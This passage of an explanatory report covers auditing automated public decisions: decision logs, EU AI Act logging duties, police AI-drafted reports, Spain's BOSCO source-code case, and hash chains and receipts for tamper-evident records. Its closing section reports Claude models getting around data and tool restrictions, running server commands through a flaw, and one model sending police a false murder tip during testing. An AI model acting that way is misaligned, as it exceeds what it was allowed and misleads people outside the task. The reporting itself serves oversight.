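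The same paper rates how much of the Decision Event Schema different systems can fill in. Systems that only apply written rules can fill in five of the six groups almost automatically. Systems that combine rules with a model can fill in some groups, and AI agents can fill in none, because they spread a decision over many steps and often over several companies. These are Solozobov's own analytical ratings, and nobody has tested them on running systems. The model's opacity matters less for reading payslips than the ratings might suggest, because an auditor can compare the model's figure with the payslip. It matters much more for a risk score, because no document shows the correct score.

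### A layer in plain language

The trace printed above is a translation of the record into plain language. In Solozobov's format, the full record would be a file of 5 to 20 kilobytes, or several pages of labels such as "decision_logic" followed by codes and values. Experts need that file, for example to find every decision by reader 4.1, but most applicants could not use it.

So the record needs a second layer in ordinary language. The refusal letter could include the sentence "We read your payslips as 2,050, 2,050 and 2,710 euros." Many applicants would notice the mistake at once, without an audit. A letter stating only that their income exceeds the limit would also match the record, but it would give them nothing to compare with their payslips.

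The two layers should be linked, so that a reader can go from the sentence to the stored figure and from there to the image of the payslip. Otherwise the readable version is a separate account that may differ from what happened, especially if a language model writes it. It's safer for ordinary software to insert the stored figures into a fixed sentence. But no fixed sentence can explain how an official weighed a letter about a disability, so the official has to write those reasons.

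### Reasons in the EU's database of moderation decisions

The largest public collection of decisions with stated grounds comes from social media and other online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, a platform that removes or restricts a post must give the user a statement of reasons. All but small platforms must also send these statements to a public database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023. Each entry lists the restriction, the law or clause in the platform's terms that the post supposedly broke, a short explanation, and whether automated tools found the post or made the decision.

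Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The Digital Services Act Transparency Database*, examined all 353 million entries that the eight largest social media platforms submitted to the database in its first 100 days. They compared the entries with the platforms' own transparency reports and found that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent. X had the most inconsistencies. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023), in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, found that platforms attributed most decisions to automated tools, while X reported using none. One of the most common reasons platforms gave was that content fell outside the scope of their service, and an outsider can learn little from that about what was wrong with the post.

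Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, partly blame the database's design, which leaves platforms a lot of discretion over what they report. All three studies cover the database's first months, and reporting may have improved since.

The main limitation for an auditor is that the database does not contain the posts. Better reporting would not fix this, because platforms must, for good reason, leave out personal data. Outsiders can count how often a platform cites each rule and find entries that contradict each other, but they cannot check whether a particular post broke the rule. The user who wrote the post can compare it with the stated ground, but sees only one case.

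### Privacy, storage and security

Storage is a weak reason for a city not to keep full records. Full records of 10,000 applications in Solozobov's format would take up at most about 200 megabytes. Three photographed payslips per application, at two megabytes each, would add 60 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. By Solozobov's estimate, even the slowest of five techniques for protecting logs can handle at least three full records a second, so the city could log all 10,000 applications in under an hour. Systems that check thousands of card payments a second, the sort Solozobov had in mind, do have to weigh complete records against storage and speed.

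Privacy is a more serious objection. A payslip reveals a person's employer and often much more. In Germany, for example, the church tax can reveal their religion. A store of payslips is attractive to thieves, and a more complete log would do more damage if it leaked. Detailed logs also record how staff work, and Ojewale and colleagues warn that they should not be used to monitor employees.

Hashing everything would protect applicants less than it appears to. An amount below 10,000 euros has only a million possible values in cents, so a computer can quickly hash them all and find the match. The city can prevent this by adding a secret value before hashing, but a lay auditor still can't read the result.

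Keeping the payslips in the case file and only a reference to them in the log seems a better compromise. Ojewale and colleagues suggest something similar, where the main trail holds hashes and edited summaries that point to fuller logs under stricter access rules. Applicants could then see everything about their own case, while outside auditors might get a sample with the names blacked out. The city should also log who opens the files. Saving only the part of each image that shows the net amount would leave nobody able to check whose payslip it was or which month it covered.

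A log that makes every change detectable is hard to reconcile with a right to have personal data erased. Solozobov suggests, among other options, revoking encryption keys. The city would encrypt the payslip and later destroy the key, so that nobody could read the image but the chain of log entries would remain intact.

Some audits require more personal data than the decision did. To find out whether the city refuses more eligible households in one district than in others, an auditor needs the district in every trace. To find ethnic discrimination, the auditor may need data on ethnic origin, which the city had no reason to collect for the grant. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the AI Act, lets more organisations process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, though only exceptionally and where strictly necessary.

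Few developers seem to log anything of the kind. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) studied 85 machine-learning projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They chose projects that showed some concern for responsible AI, yet the developers did not log measures of fairness, privacy or explainability. Of 5,733 uses of responsible-AI tools in the code, only 2.1% concerned fairness.

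### Logging under the EU AI Act

The AI Act will make some logging compulsory for high-risk systems. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, so the housing grant system would probably be covered. The Act exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, but that exemption would be hard to justify for the city's model, because its reading of a payslip can decide the case.

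Article 12 requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. The law lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). Those logs must cover the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The law has no such list for a benefits system. The article also does not mention resistance to tampering, although Solozobov counts it among the requirements.

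*Article 19* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Providers are the companies or authorities that develop a system or have it developed under their own name. *Article 26* (European Commission) places the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use a system. If the city's model runs on a company's servers, the company may control some of the logs and the city others, and an auditor would need both sets.

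Six months may be too short. If the city refuses the household in June and a court hears the case a year later, the court won't be able to consult a log deleted in December. A period that suits the purpose should arguably last until any appeal is over, but the Act doesn't explicitly require this.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the amendment moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as lifts, which already fall under certain EU safety laws, the duties begin on 2 August 2028.

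The delay was partly due to late technical standards, according to the amending regulation. These standards are supposed to tell providers how to comply. They matter a good deal for logging because, as appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* points out, the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been working on a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which was still a draft in 2025.

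Older standards only partly fill the gap. Solozobov notes that the US security catalogue NIST SP 800-53 prescribes what an audit record should cover but gives no format. The web standard PROV describes where data came from but does not provide for a human override. On Solozobov's reading, the smallest valid record in the Decision Event Schema would satisfy Article 12's basic duty to record events automatically, even though it contains neither the payslips nor the figures the model took from them.

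## Getting the record, and what to do when it is missing or withheld

The household that applied in June received a letter saying that its income was too high. The figure that would expose the mistake, 2,710 euros for May, is in the city's files. The household can get it in several ways, and it makes sense to start with the easiest, which also reveal the names of documents to ask for later.

| Attempt, in order | What it can produce | Preparation needed |
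|---|---|---|
| Read published documents | Rules, contracts, manuals, register entries | None |
| Ask for one's own file | Much of the trace of one's own case | None |
| File a freedom-of-information request | Settings, logs, test results, statistics | A short briefing |
| Complain to an oversight body | An order to release what the operator refused | A short briefing |
| Go to court | A binding order | Professional skill |
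| Collect evidence from affected people | Facts that do not depend on the operator | A short briefing |

A lay auditor can take every step alone except the court case, and can start collecting evidence from affected people without waiting for the other attempts to fail.

### Published documents and one's own file

Contracts with suppliers are often already online among city council meeting papers, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group. Some suppliers also publish their manuals. A manual is worth reading early because it shows what the software records, and so what an auditor can ask for.

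A published AI policy doesn't prove that an authority uses AI. California requires every police force to have a policy on AI-written reports. In its order to comply, the San Diego Police Department (2025) notes that this requirement applies whether or not a force has AI programs.

The next step is to ask for your own file. In the EU, data protection law entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, normally free of charge and within a month. A separate right to an explanation of certain decisions covers the reasons. Someone who asks for "all data on my application" may get an address and a copy of the refusal, so the household should ask specifically for the images of its payslips as the city received them, the amounts the software read from them, and the average it calculated. If the city argues that the version number of its payslip reader is not personal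 data, the household can ask for it under freedom-of-information law.

The household should send the request early, because once the AI Act's logging duties apply, operators will be allowed to delete some logs after six months. In the same letter, the household can ask the city to keep everything on the case until the dispute is over. The deadline for appealing against the refusal usually keeps running while the household waits for the record, so it should appeal first and add the evidence when it arrives.

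### Asking for documents by name

A freedom-of-information request asks a public body for documents that need not concern the person asking. In spring 2025, EFF sent such requests to dozens of American police forces about a tool that drafts police reports, and then published the wording it had used. It asked for particular kinds of document, most of which have a counterpart in the housing office:

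- the contract with the supplier of the payslip reader, including annexes and amendments
- the current settings, for which a screenshot is enough, and the instructions given to the model
- manuals, staff guidelines and training slides
- reports on any trial or evaluation
- the log of software changes, with versions and dates
- emails with the supplier that mention the payslip reader by name

In its requests, EFF also told the clerk how to produce the records. For one kind of log, it explained how to sort the officers by recent activity and export the first ten. The clerk could search another kind only by name, so EFF asked for the log of the first officer to come up under each of the letters M, J and S. This approach doesn't always work. The sheriff's office in Monroe County, New York, sent logs with no mention of the tool.

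Cost is a common obstacle. Two agencies found large numbers of matching reports, but EFF cut its request to ten after seeing the estimated price. EFF recommends requesting a few weeks of records at a time and offering to narrow the request if it proves expensive. Agencies can also withhold some records entirely. California exempts the narrative part of police reports from disclosure, and some agencies claimed that even their settings were exempt.

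None of this takes legal training. Around 3,000 people have signed up for a free email course on requesting public information, according to the *Management Report 2025* from Civio, a Spanish non-profit newsroom that campaigns for open government.

### Draft One: drafts that nobody kept

A request can't produce a record that the operator never saved. EFF was investigating Draft One, a tool from Axon, an American company that sells Tasers and body cameras to the police. It uses a language model to turn body-camera audio into a draft report. The officer fills in the gaps the software marked in brackets, corrects any mistakes, signs a statement that the report is accurate, and can then paste the text into the force's own records system.

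In July 2025, EFF reported that the software's draft of a police report disappeared when the officer closed the window. The system kept no later versions either. If a report contained a false statement, nobody could tell from the record whether it came from the software or the officer.

Axon chose this design. At a panel discussion, its senior product manager for generative AI said the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches for our customers" and for attorneys' offices. A colleague compared the tool to a word processor, arguing that nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report typed by hand. EFF answered that a typed report has one author, whereas here a company's software produces one text and an officer submits another, so there are two records. EFF seems right. Axon's concern about disclosure also counts against the design, because although handing over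 drafts takes some work, the defence would mostly want them when they differ from the signed report.

Draft One, which uses AI to draft police reports, logged when an officer requested a draft, signed the statement or changed the settings. But the police could only look up these entries one officer or one report at a time. When EFF asked the police in Lafayette, Indiana, for their AI-drafted reports, the department said it could not list them and closed the request. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000, written between December 2024 and March 2025. Unlike Lafayette, Palm Beach required officers to end each such report with a sentence naming Draft One, so a clerk could find them all by searching for the name.

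This kind of disclosure makes reports easy to find but doesn't show who wrote what. In November 2026, a court commissioner in Maricopa County, Arizona, had to decide whether an arrest report from the town of Gilbert, which ended with the Draft One sentence, gave enough grounds to hold a woman. The commissioner accepted two minor charges but gave the evidence limited weight because there was little information on how much the AI had contributed, according to ABC15's local television report *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*. In a drink-driving case that month, in which the police report was written using a rival product, the commissioner found no probable cause and released the suspect. Gilbert's police say they know of no other commissioner in the county who has raised such concerns.

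As Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* reports, the general counsel of the Massachusetts police chiefs' association told an October 2026 conference that a police force should be able to prove how a report was produced, because the officer has to testify about it and the software can't.

### What California now requires

California passed a law on AI-written police reports, SB 524, in October 2025. Public defenders sponsored it and two police associations opposed it (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 524*, 2025). Under California's *Penal Code section 13663*, a report written wholly or partly by AI must say so and name every AI program used. For as long as the agency keeps the official report, it must also keep the first draft and an audit trail that identifies at least the person who used the AI and any footage that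 went into the report.

The law covers only the first draft, defined as text "produced solely by artificial intelligence". An earlier version of the bill, available on the legislation website LegiPlex, would have required agencies to keep every draft, and some summaries still describe that rule. LCW's *SB 524 creates recordkeeping requirements for AI assisted police reports*, a law firm's notice, states that agencies must keep all drafts and that the audit trail must show who made edits. The enacted law contains neither requirement. The law's section is about a page long, and anyone planning a request would do better to read it than a summary.

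When the governor signed the bill, EFF pointed out that Draft One could not comply with it. Axon has since changed the product. The *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, describes a setting, planned for December 2025, that keeps the original draft. The setting is available only to American law enforcement and is off by default because, Axon says, forces may first need to update their retention rules. A Californian force that uses Draft One with the setting off is probably breaking the law, unless it saves the drafts some other way. Whether the setting is on is therefore one of the first things for an auditor to ask, and the log now shows when an administrator changes it.

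Even with the setting on, a force can lose drafts if it turns on a second option, which deletes each draft along with the footage it came from. If a force keeps reports longer than footage, the draft will be deleted while the report still exists, which California does not allow. Axon's guide advises such forces to leave that option off.

### What the saved draft can show

A reader needs no preparation to compare the first draft with the signed report and mark every sentence that changed. Anything that appears only in the signed report was added after the software had finished. The edited versions in between are still not saved, so the comparison can't show the stages of editing or which corrections, if any, a supervisor requested.

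The source of a sentence in the draft itself is harder to trace. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) cites a news report about a test in Australia in which the draft claimed that someone with a hidden firearm had earlier threatened a woman's life. On the recording, the woman said there had been no threats. The officers caught the mistake because they were trying the tool on an old case and compared the draft with the footage.

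If a sentence like that appears in both a signed report and its first draft, the threat might have come from the model or from the officer's own account. Draft One now lets officers type or dictate notes before it writes, and it works those notes into the narrative. The saved draft looks the same either way. Axon does not store the notes, and the log records only that the officer provided some. If the log shows that the officer added nothing, and no other field of the report mentions a threat, the recording can show whether the model made it up. EFF expected the California law to let judges and auditors readily see which parts the officer wrote and which the computer wrote, but they still can't do this for reports that began with an officer's notes.

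The setting can't recover drafts that no one saved before it existed, so for those an auditor can at best establish who used the tool, when, and on which recording. If the recording survives, a defendant's lawyer can still compare it with the signed report. That comparison can show that a statement is false, even if nobody can find out who is responsible for it.

One of EFF's 2025 findings is out of date, because Axon's current guide describes a report on the use of Draft One across all officers in an agency. An agency that gave Lafayette's answer today would be less convincing, and an applicant could send it the guide's instructions.

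### BOSCO: code that a ministry withheld

Spain offers vulnerable households a discount on electricity bills, the *bono social*. The ministry responsible for energy runs a program called BOSCO that checks whether applicants meet the legal conditions. As far as outsiders can tell, BOSCO applies fixed rules and doesn't learn from data, so it should be easier to check than a language model.

AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, reports in *Spain* that the discount is worth 85 euros a year to someone earning less than 940 euros a month and 137 euros to someone earning less than 470. Over half a million applicants were refused. Civio reported in *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) that only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries were getting the discount. It blamed the complicated procedure, a lack of information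 about the reasons for refusals, and errors in BOSCO, which was turning away people who were entitled to help.

Civio had asked the ministry for the source code in 2018. The ministry did not reply, which counted as a refusal. Civio then complained to the Council for Transparency and Good Governance, the body that handles such disputes. In February 2019 the council ordered the release of the technical documentation and test results but held that intellectual property protected the code. The complaint was the last step a lay auditor could easily have taken alone. Civio went to court, lost in December 2021, appealed, and lost again in April 2024.

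In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) overturned those decisions. Its judgment, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, gives Civio the right to the source code. Civio has published a full English translation of the judgment, which it announced in *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard*.

### Security and intellectual property

The government had relied on two technical reports. In one, an official in charge of the ministry's computing warned that someone who knew the code could mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's machines or access applicants' personal data. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) adds that the government feared for the tax agency's data. In the other report, an expert from the National Cryptologic Centre argued that opening any source code creates vulnerabilities.

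According to Civio's account of the ruling, the Supreme Court accepted that publishing code can carry risks, but objected that the lower courts had taken the warnings at face value without weighing them against the public interest in this particular program. If it were enough to say that open code is less secure, no one could ever obtain the code of any public program. The court also noted that developers can generally foresee such risks and design for them. Outside scrutiny can even improve security, because independent readers may find weaknesses that the developers missed, and the court gave the example of Radar Covid, Spain's contact-tracing app. Applicants' data is separate from the program that processes it, and Civio had asked only for the program.

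The court found that the government had never explained how disclosure would harm intellectual property. The state owned BOSCO and wasn't selling it, so there was little commercial value to protect. The government had also cited several other legal limits, including economic policy and the confidentiality of decision-making, but the court dismissed them because nobody had given reasons for them.

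The public interest was strong because BOSCO's decisions were automatic and came without reasons, and a single error could deny the discount to thousands of people. The court also remarked that Spain had no independent authority to check that such programs worked properly.

This reasoning is convincing for a program that applies published conditions. An applicant who learns from the code that the income limit is 940 euros has learned nothing that isn't in the law. The case for secrecy is stronger when the software is used to detect fraud, since people who knew exactly what raises their score could arrange their applications to keep it low. It is also stronger when a private company owns the software and earns its income from it. The invented city bought its payslip reader, so it could raise this commercial objection, which the Spanish government could not. The ruling allows for such an objection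 because courts are to weigh concrete risks case by case. Even then, an operator can often release the documents a lay auditor needs most, such as test results and the applicable rule, without releasing the code.

The Spanish judges gave more weight to source code than the German judges did in the voting-machine case, but the rulings are compatible. The Spanish court also held that authorities must explain in understandable terms how their algorithms work, and a programmer who finds an error in BOSCO can describe it to everyone else. The German court required a check that voters could carry out themselves.

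### After the judgment

The ministry had not handed over the code by the end of 2025, according to Civio's *Management Report 2025*, which lists enforcing the judgment as a goal for 2026. Nothing public suggests that it has done so since. In late August 2026, Civio's *News* page in English did not announce a delivery. The case files published in Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* include a functional analysis of BOSCO and a set of use cases, which the ministry released after the 2019 decision, but they do not list the code. So nobody outside the government has been able to report what the code shows, including whether it contains errors beyond those already known.

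This is not unusual in Spain. Civio counted 1,266 transparency rulings that authorities had failed to follow between 2015 and March 2025, including 324 that concerned central government. Vink (2026) reports in *Hidden automated decisions for social services* that Civio now has a grant of 25,000 euros to map where authorities resist the BOSCO ruling, record the arguments they use and pick two or three cases for new lawsuits. Civio is also preparing new requests that cite the judgment, including requests to social security and employment services.

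Spending seven years in court over a discount of 137 euros a year would be absurd for an individual applicant, but it makes sense for an organisation that acts for many people. An applicant can still benefit by quoting the judgment in a letter, which is free.

### Who holds what

Information asymmetry means that one party to a dealing knows far more about it than another. An applicant usually knows less than the authority, but the authority may know less than its supplier.

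In August 2024, a journalist asked the police in Frederick, Colorado, for their Draft One reports. Axon, the supplier, first told the department that it would have to search each officer's log. But Axon tracked the use of Draft One internally, and within days it sent the department code for extracting the data in future. The department could not answer a question about its own reports until its supplier helped. When a public body replies that it has no such records, an auditor should therefore ask whether the supplier has them and whether anyone has asked the supplier. Another reason to request the contract is that it may give the public body a right to the data. If it doesn't, that is worth reporting.

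In the BOSCO case, the state owned the software and held the information itself. But even if the ministry handed over the complete code, an auditor could not tell from it alone why BOSCO had refused a particular widow in 2018. The auditor would also need to know which version ran that day and what income data the program received about her.

In the housing grant case too, a programmer could read all the source code of grant software 12.3 without finding a fault, because the misread payslip reached the software as data. The payslip reader's code would help even less, because a language model's output depends mostly on numbers set during training, which are not part of the code. The household would learn more from the single line in its file that gives the May income as 2,710 euros.

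### Evidence from the people affected

Applicants also know things that the authority doesn't, such as the actual figures on their payslips. Civio used this kind of knowledge long before it won in court. It had built its own program to help people through the complicated procedure by telling them whether they qualified for the electricity discount. Dozens of municipalities, charities and media outlets put the program on their websites. According to a page from the Italian university LUMSA, people who used both Civio's program and BOSCO sometimes got different results. These differences revealed the errors without access to the source code.

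This method works for any decision that follows written rules. The checker uses the rules and the applicant's own documents to work out what the result should have been, then compares it with the letter. A difference doesn't prove that the authority is wrong, since the checker may have misunderstood a condition or used an outdated limit, so each one needs a second check by hand. Civio needed programmers because its tool had to serve thousands of people, but a calculator is enough for the housing grant.

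A tenants' association could ask three-person households that were refused to bring their letters and payslips to a meeting. Volunteers could then check each refusal against the income limit, no matter what the city withholds. They would need a short briefing on which payslips count and how gross pay differs from net pay. Two volunteers could do each calculation separately, and they could record only the result so that the association doesn't collect sensitive documents.

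Such a collection can't show how common the errors are, because people who suspect a mistake are more likely to come forward. It also won't work for a risk score, which an applicant can't calculate at home. But a handful of proven errors gives people stronger grounds to demand that the authority's system be examined. In the German speeding case, the court held that a judge must examine an approved device's reading only if there are concrete signs of a fault. Papers the household already has, such as a refusal letter and three payslips that average 2,090 euros, can together be a concrete sign.

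## Checking that the record is complete and unaltered

The log of housing refusals that the city hands over could be wrong in three ways. Someone may have changed or deleted an entry. The system may have failed to record some decisions. An entry may also have been false from the start, like the line that gives the June household's May income as 2,710 euros. A check that finds one of these faults can easily miss the others.

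| Check | Entry changed or deleted later | Entry never made | Entry false from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate the log's hashes and compare the last one with a published copy | Yes | No | No |
| Compare the log with a receipt the applicant holds | Yes, for that applicant | Only if the city issued the receipt when the application arrived | No |
| Compare the log with the letters the city posted | Only deletions | Yes, if the city posted a letter | No |
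| Compare the entry with the payslips | Sometimes | No | Yes |

### How a chain of hashes reveals a change

A tamper-evident log is built so that a checker can detect later changes to its entries. Most such logs use hashes, which are short strings that software calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. No published method can find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

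In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from that entry's content and the previous entry's hash. The small prototype that Ojewale and colleagues built uses SHA-256. Its first entry has no predecessor, so the software uses the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash.

A toy chain with three-digit codes works the same way, and you can follow it with a pocket calculator. Each entry records the household's average income and the number of payslips the official compared with the amounts the model had read. The entry's code comes from adding both numbers to the previous code, multiplying the total by 37 and keeping the last three digits. The first entry uses 0 as the previous code.

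| Decision | Average income | Payslips compared | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: granted | 1,943 | 0 | (0 + 1,943 + 0) × 37 = 71,891 | 891 |
| 2: refused (the June household) | 2,270 | 0 | (891 + 2,270 + 0) × 37 = 116,957 | 957 |
| 3: granted | 2,025 | 0 | (957 + 2,025 + 0) × 37 = 110,334 | 334 |

The June household complains, and someone in the housing office changes the 0 in the second entry to a 3 to make it look as if the official had checked the payslips. Recalculating that entry now gives 117,068, so its code should be 068, but the log still has 957. If the culprit replaces 957 with 068, the third entry's code is wrong, because it should now be 441 and the log has 334. If the culprit replaces that code too, the chain runs 891, 068, 441 and contains no error.

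Only someone who wrote down 334 before the change can now tell that the log was altered. The city therefore has to regularly publish the latest hash or give it to people it doesn't control. It could print the hash in the council's minutes and send it to the tenants' association. The latest hash is enough to check the whole log because it depends on every entry before it.

Ojewale and colleagues write that auditors can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log, but this works only if the auditors got the last hash from a source other than the log. Otherwise, the city could delete the third decision and the replay would find no errors, because the first two still form a valid chain. Their design offers remedies, such as depositing hashes with an outside timestamping service or having a neutral party keep the ledger.

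Entries made since the city last published a hash are unprotected. If it publishes one every Friday, someone can rewrite Tuesday's refusals on Thursday without leaving a sign. Publishing one every day would cost the city almost nothing.

### Checking one entry without reading the rest

An auditor needs every entry in a chain to replay it, including the incomes of strangers. A Merkle tree, which arranges the hashes in pairs, removes this need.

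For a log of eight decisions, the software hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four. It repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. The city publishes the root.

Say the June household's decision is the third of the eight. The city gives the household its own entry and three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the joint hash of entries 1 and 2, and the joint hash of entries 5 to 8. The household's software hashes the entry and combines the result with each of the three in turn. If the final hash matches the published root, the entry was in the log, in exactly this form, when the city published the root. The household needs only nine hashes from the city for a log of 405 refusals, and 17 for one of 100,000.

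The city could still cheat by keeping two versions of the log and showing the household the root of one and the auditors the root of the other. It can't do this if everyone looks up the root in the same public place. A successful check covers just one entry, so the household can't tell from it whether its neighbour's refusal is in the log.

### Receipts

A household can also keep some of the evidence itself. When the city logs a decision, it could give the household a receipt with the entry's hash and a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. If the city later changes or deletes the entry, the household can show the receipt and demand the original record.

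Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built a prototype that issues such receipts whenever software applies a written policy to a request for an AI system. The main concern was that software can answer before it saves the record, so a power cut in between would erase the evidence of a decision that has already taken effect. Each receipt therefore states whether the record had reached permanent storage. If saving fails, the system stops instead of continuing with a gap in its numbering.

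Beshane measured how fast this runs on a single Apple computer. Applying the policy without any record took about a millionth of a second. With a signed record that a crash could still erase, the typical request took 0.14 milliseconds, and the system handled about 27,000 requests a second. When the system waited for each record to reach permanent storage, a request took 16 milliseconds and the rate fell to about 240 a second. Adding parallel workers didn't raise that rate, because the system writes its entries one at a time. Building and signing a Merkle tree over 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds.

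Even 240 a second is ample for a housing office, so the city has no good reason to use the faster mode.

The prototype has considerable limits, most of which Beshane points out. The tests used one simple text-matching policy and no language model. The system accepts the model's name, the user's identity and the time from other software without checking them, so it can sign false statements. Whoever holds the signing key can leave out recent records before they enter a tree. An attacker who can replace the code, the keys and the logs together can defeat the whole scheme. The person checking a receipt must get the public key from an independent source, because a forger could send a matching key with a fake receipt.

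If the city issues receipts only when it logs decisions, a household whose decision it never logged won't have a receipt. The city can solve this without cryptography by giving each household a numbered paper slip when its application arrives.

### Counting the letters

The mail room's posting book lists 412 refusal letters sent by the invented city, but the city's log for the same period contains 405 refusals. Unless something else explains the difference, seven households were refused with no decision trace.

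An auditor should first rule out harmless explanations. The city may have posted some letters twice because the first copy came back, or posted a few at the start of the period for refusals it had logged earlier. The auditor can check by matching letters to log entries by application number. Volunteers can do this after a short briefing, and it produces a list of the missing cases as well as a total.

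Matching matters even when the totals agree, because the log could omit one refusal and contain another twice. Similarly, equal numbers of voters and votes could not show that a German voting machine had recorded the votes correctly.

Seven letters are only 1.7% of the total, but the missing cases may have something in common. They might all come from an afternoon when the server was down, or be awkward cases that officials decided by hand. If the city later produces seven entries and says it had overlooked them, an auditor can use an earlier published hash to test whether they were in the log when that hash was published.

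The comparison is reliable only to the extent that the other record is produced independently of the log. If one program both writes the log and prints the letters, a single failure could leave a household with neither a log entry nor a letter. The postal company's invoice would be a better source for the total. The tenants' association can also prove that the log is incomplete without the city's figures, by finding one genuine refusal letter whose number is missing from the log. Letters can't reveal applications that the city never answered, so to find those an auditor would compare the numbered slips with all grants, refusals, withdrawals and pending cases.

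### Proving which model produced an output

The log gives the version of the payslip reader as 4.1, but its supplier won't release it, so outsiders can't confirm that this version ran. In principle, they could confirm it with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true.

A common illustration uses a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. A colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. He shows you the balls, puts them behind his back, and either swaps them or doesn't. He then shows them again, and you tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same, you would be right half the time by luck, and the chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. Twenty correct answers in a row are therefore strong evidence that the balls differ, though he still doesn't know which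 one is red.

For the payslip reader, the supplier would first publish a hash of the numbers that make up the model. This commits the supplier to that model, because a different one would have a different hash. When the model reads a payslip, the supplier's software breaks the calculation into a very long list of simple arithmetic steps. It then produces a short proof that some set of numbers fits the published hash and, applied to this payslip, gives 2,710. The proof includes random masking so that nobody can work out the model's numbers from it. A false step anywhere in the calculation would almost certainly make the proof fail the check. If the model picks its words partly at random, the proof must also cover those choices.

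The main obstacle is the amount of computing needed to produce the proof. A large language model performs billions of multiplications for each short piece of text, and proving all of them takes far more computing than running the model. A risk score with a few dozen weights is much easier to prove. Applicants would also benefit most from a proof for this kind of score, because they have no document to compare the score with. The proof could at least show them whether the city used the same secret formula for every district.

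Even a perfect proof would not show that a decision was correct. For the June household, it would confirm that reader 4.1 read 2,710, but the household would still be refused by mistake. The proof would show that the image was the one the household sent only if it referred to the payslip hash on the household's own receipt. It would not show that the model worked well, that the official looked at the result, or that the city produced a proof for every decision.

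A proof can also be unrelated to the decision. An earlier version of Beshane's system included a zero-knowledge component, which Beshane now describes as a dummy and has removed. The released software also had not reproduced the published performance claims. An auditor told that a system is "cryptographically verified" should ask for a one-sentence statement of exactly what the proof establishes.

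### Relying on checking software

Hardly anybody calculates a SHA-256 hash by hand, so an applicant who wants to check her receipt will load it into a program and wait for a green tick. Has she then checked anything without special knowledge?

When the program shows a tick, she can't tell whether it checked the record correctly or always shows one. She could change a digit in a copy of the record and see if the program reports an error. That would expose a program that always shows a tick, but not one that rejects all altered records except the city's own forgeries.

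On the other hand, people rely on calculators, and someone who averages three payslips on her phone can reasonably say she has checked the average. She could redo that sum by hand. She can't do this with a hash, but she can run a second program from another source, and the results may differ if either program is faulty. If the programs are public, one competent person who finds a flaw can warn everyone else. With the German voting machines, by contrast, citizens had a single official examiner and could not read its reports.

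She still relies on experts to know that matching hashes mean an unaltered record, so by the standard of the voting-machine judgment she has not verified the log herself. Her check is more like a second opinion from an adviser she chose. That seems good enough for a housing grant, as long as neither the program nor the public key comes from the city.

The greater danger is that she will read too much into the tick. If a program displays "verified" next to a refusal based on 2,710 euros, it will seem to confirm the refusal. The message "This record has not changed since 11 June" would be accurate, and she would still have a reason to check the figure against the May payslip.

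### A log that nobody read in time

All these methods protect evidence that might never be read. On 9 October 2026, the AI developer Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on cases in which its Claude models had done things on real websites that nobody intended. It describes four kinds of case: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, getting around restrictions on data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. The company considers the impact of the cases it has found so far minimal.

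Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a form to the Philadelphia police. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model wrote that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. The model's instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic's provisional reading of the transcript, the stored record of what the model did, is that Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone.

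CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* gives the police dates. The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

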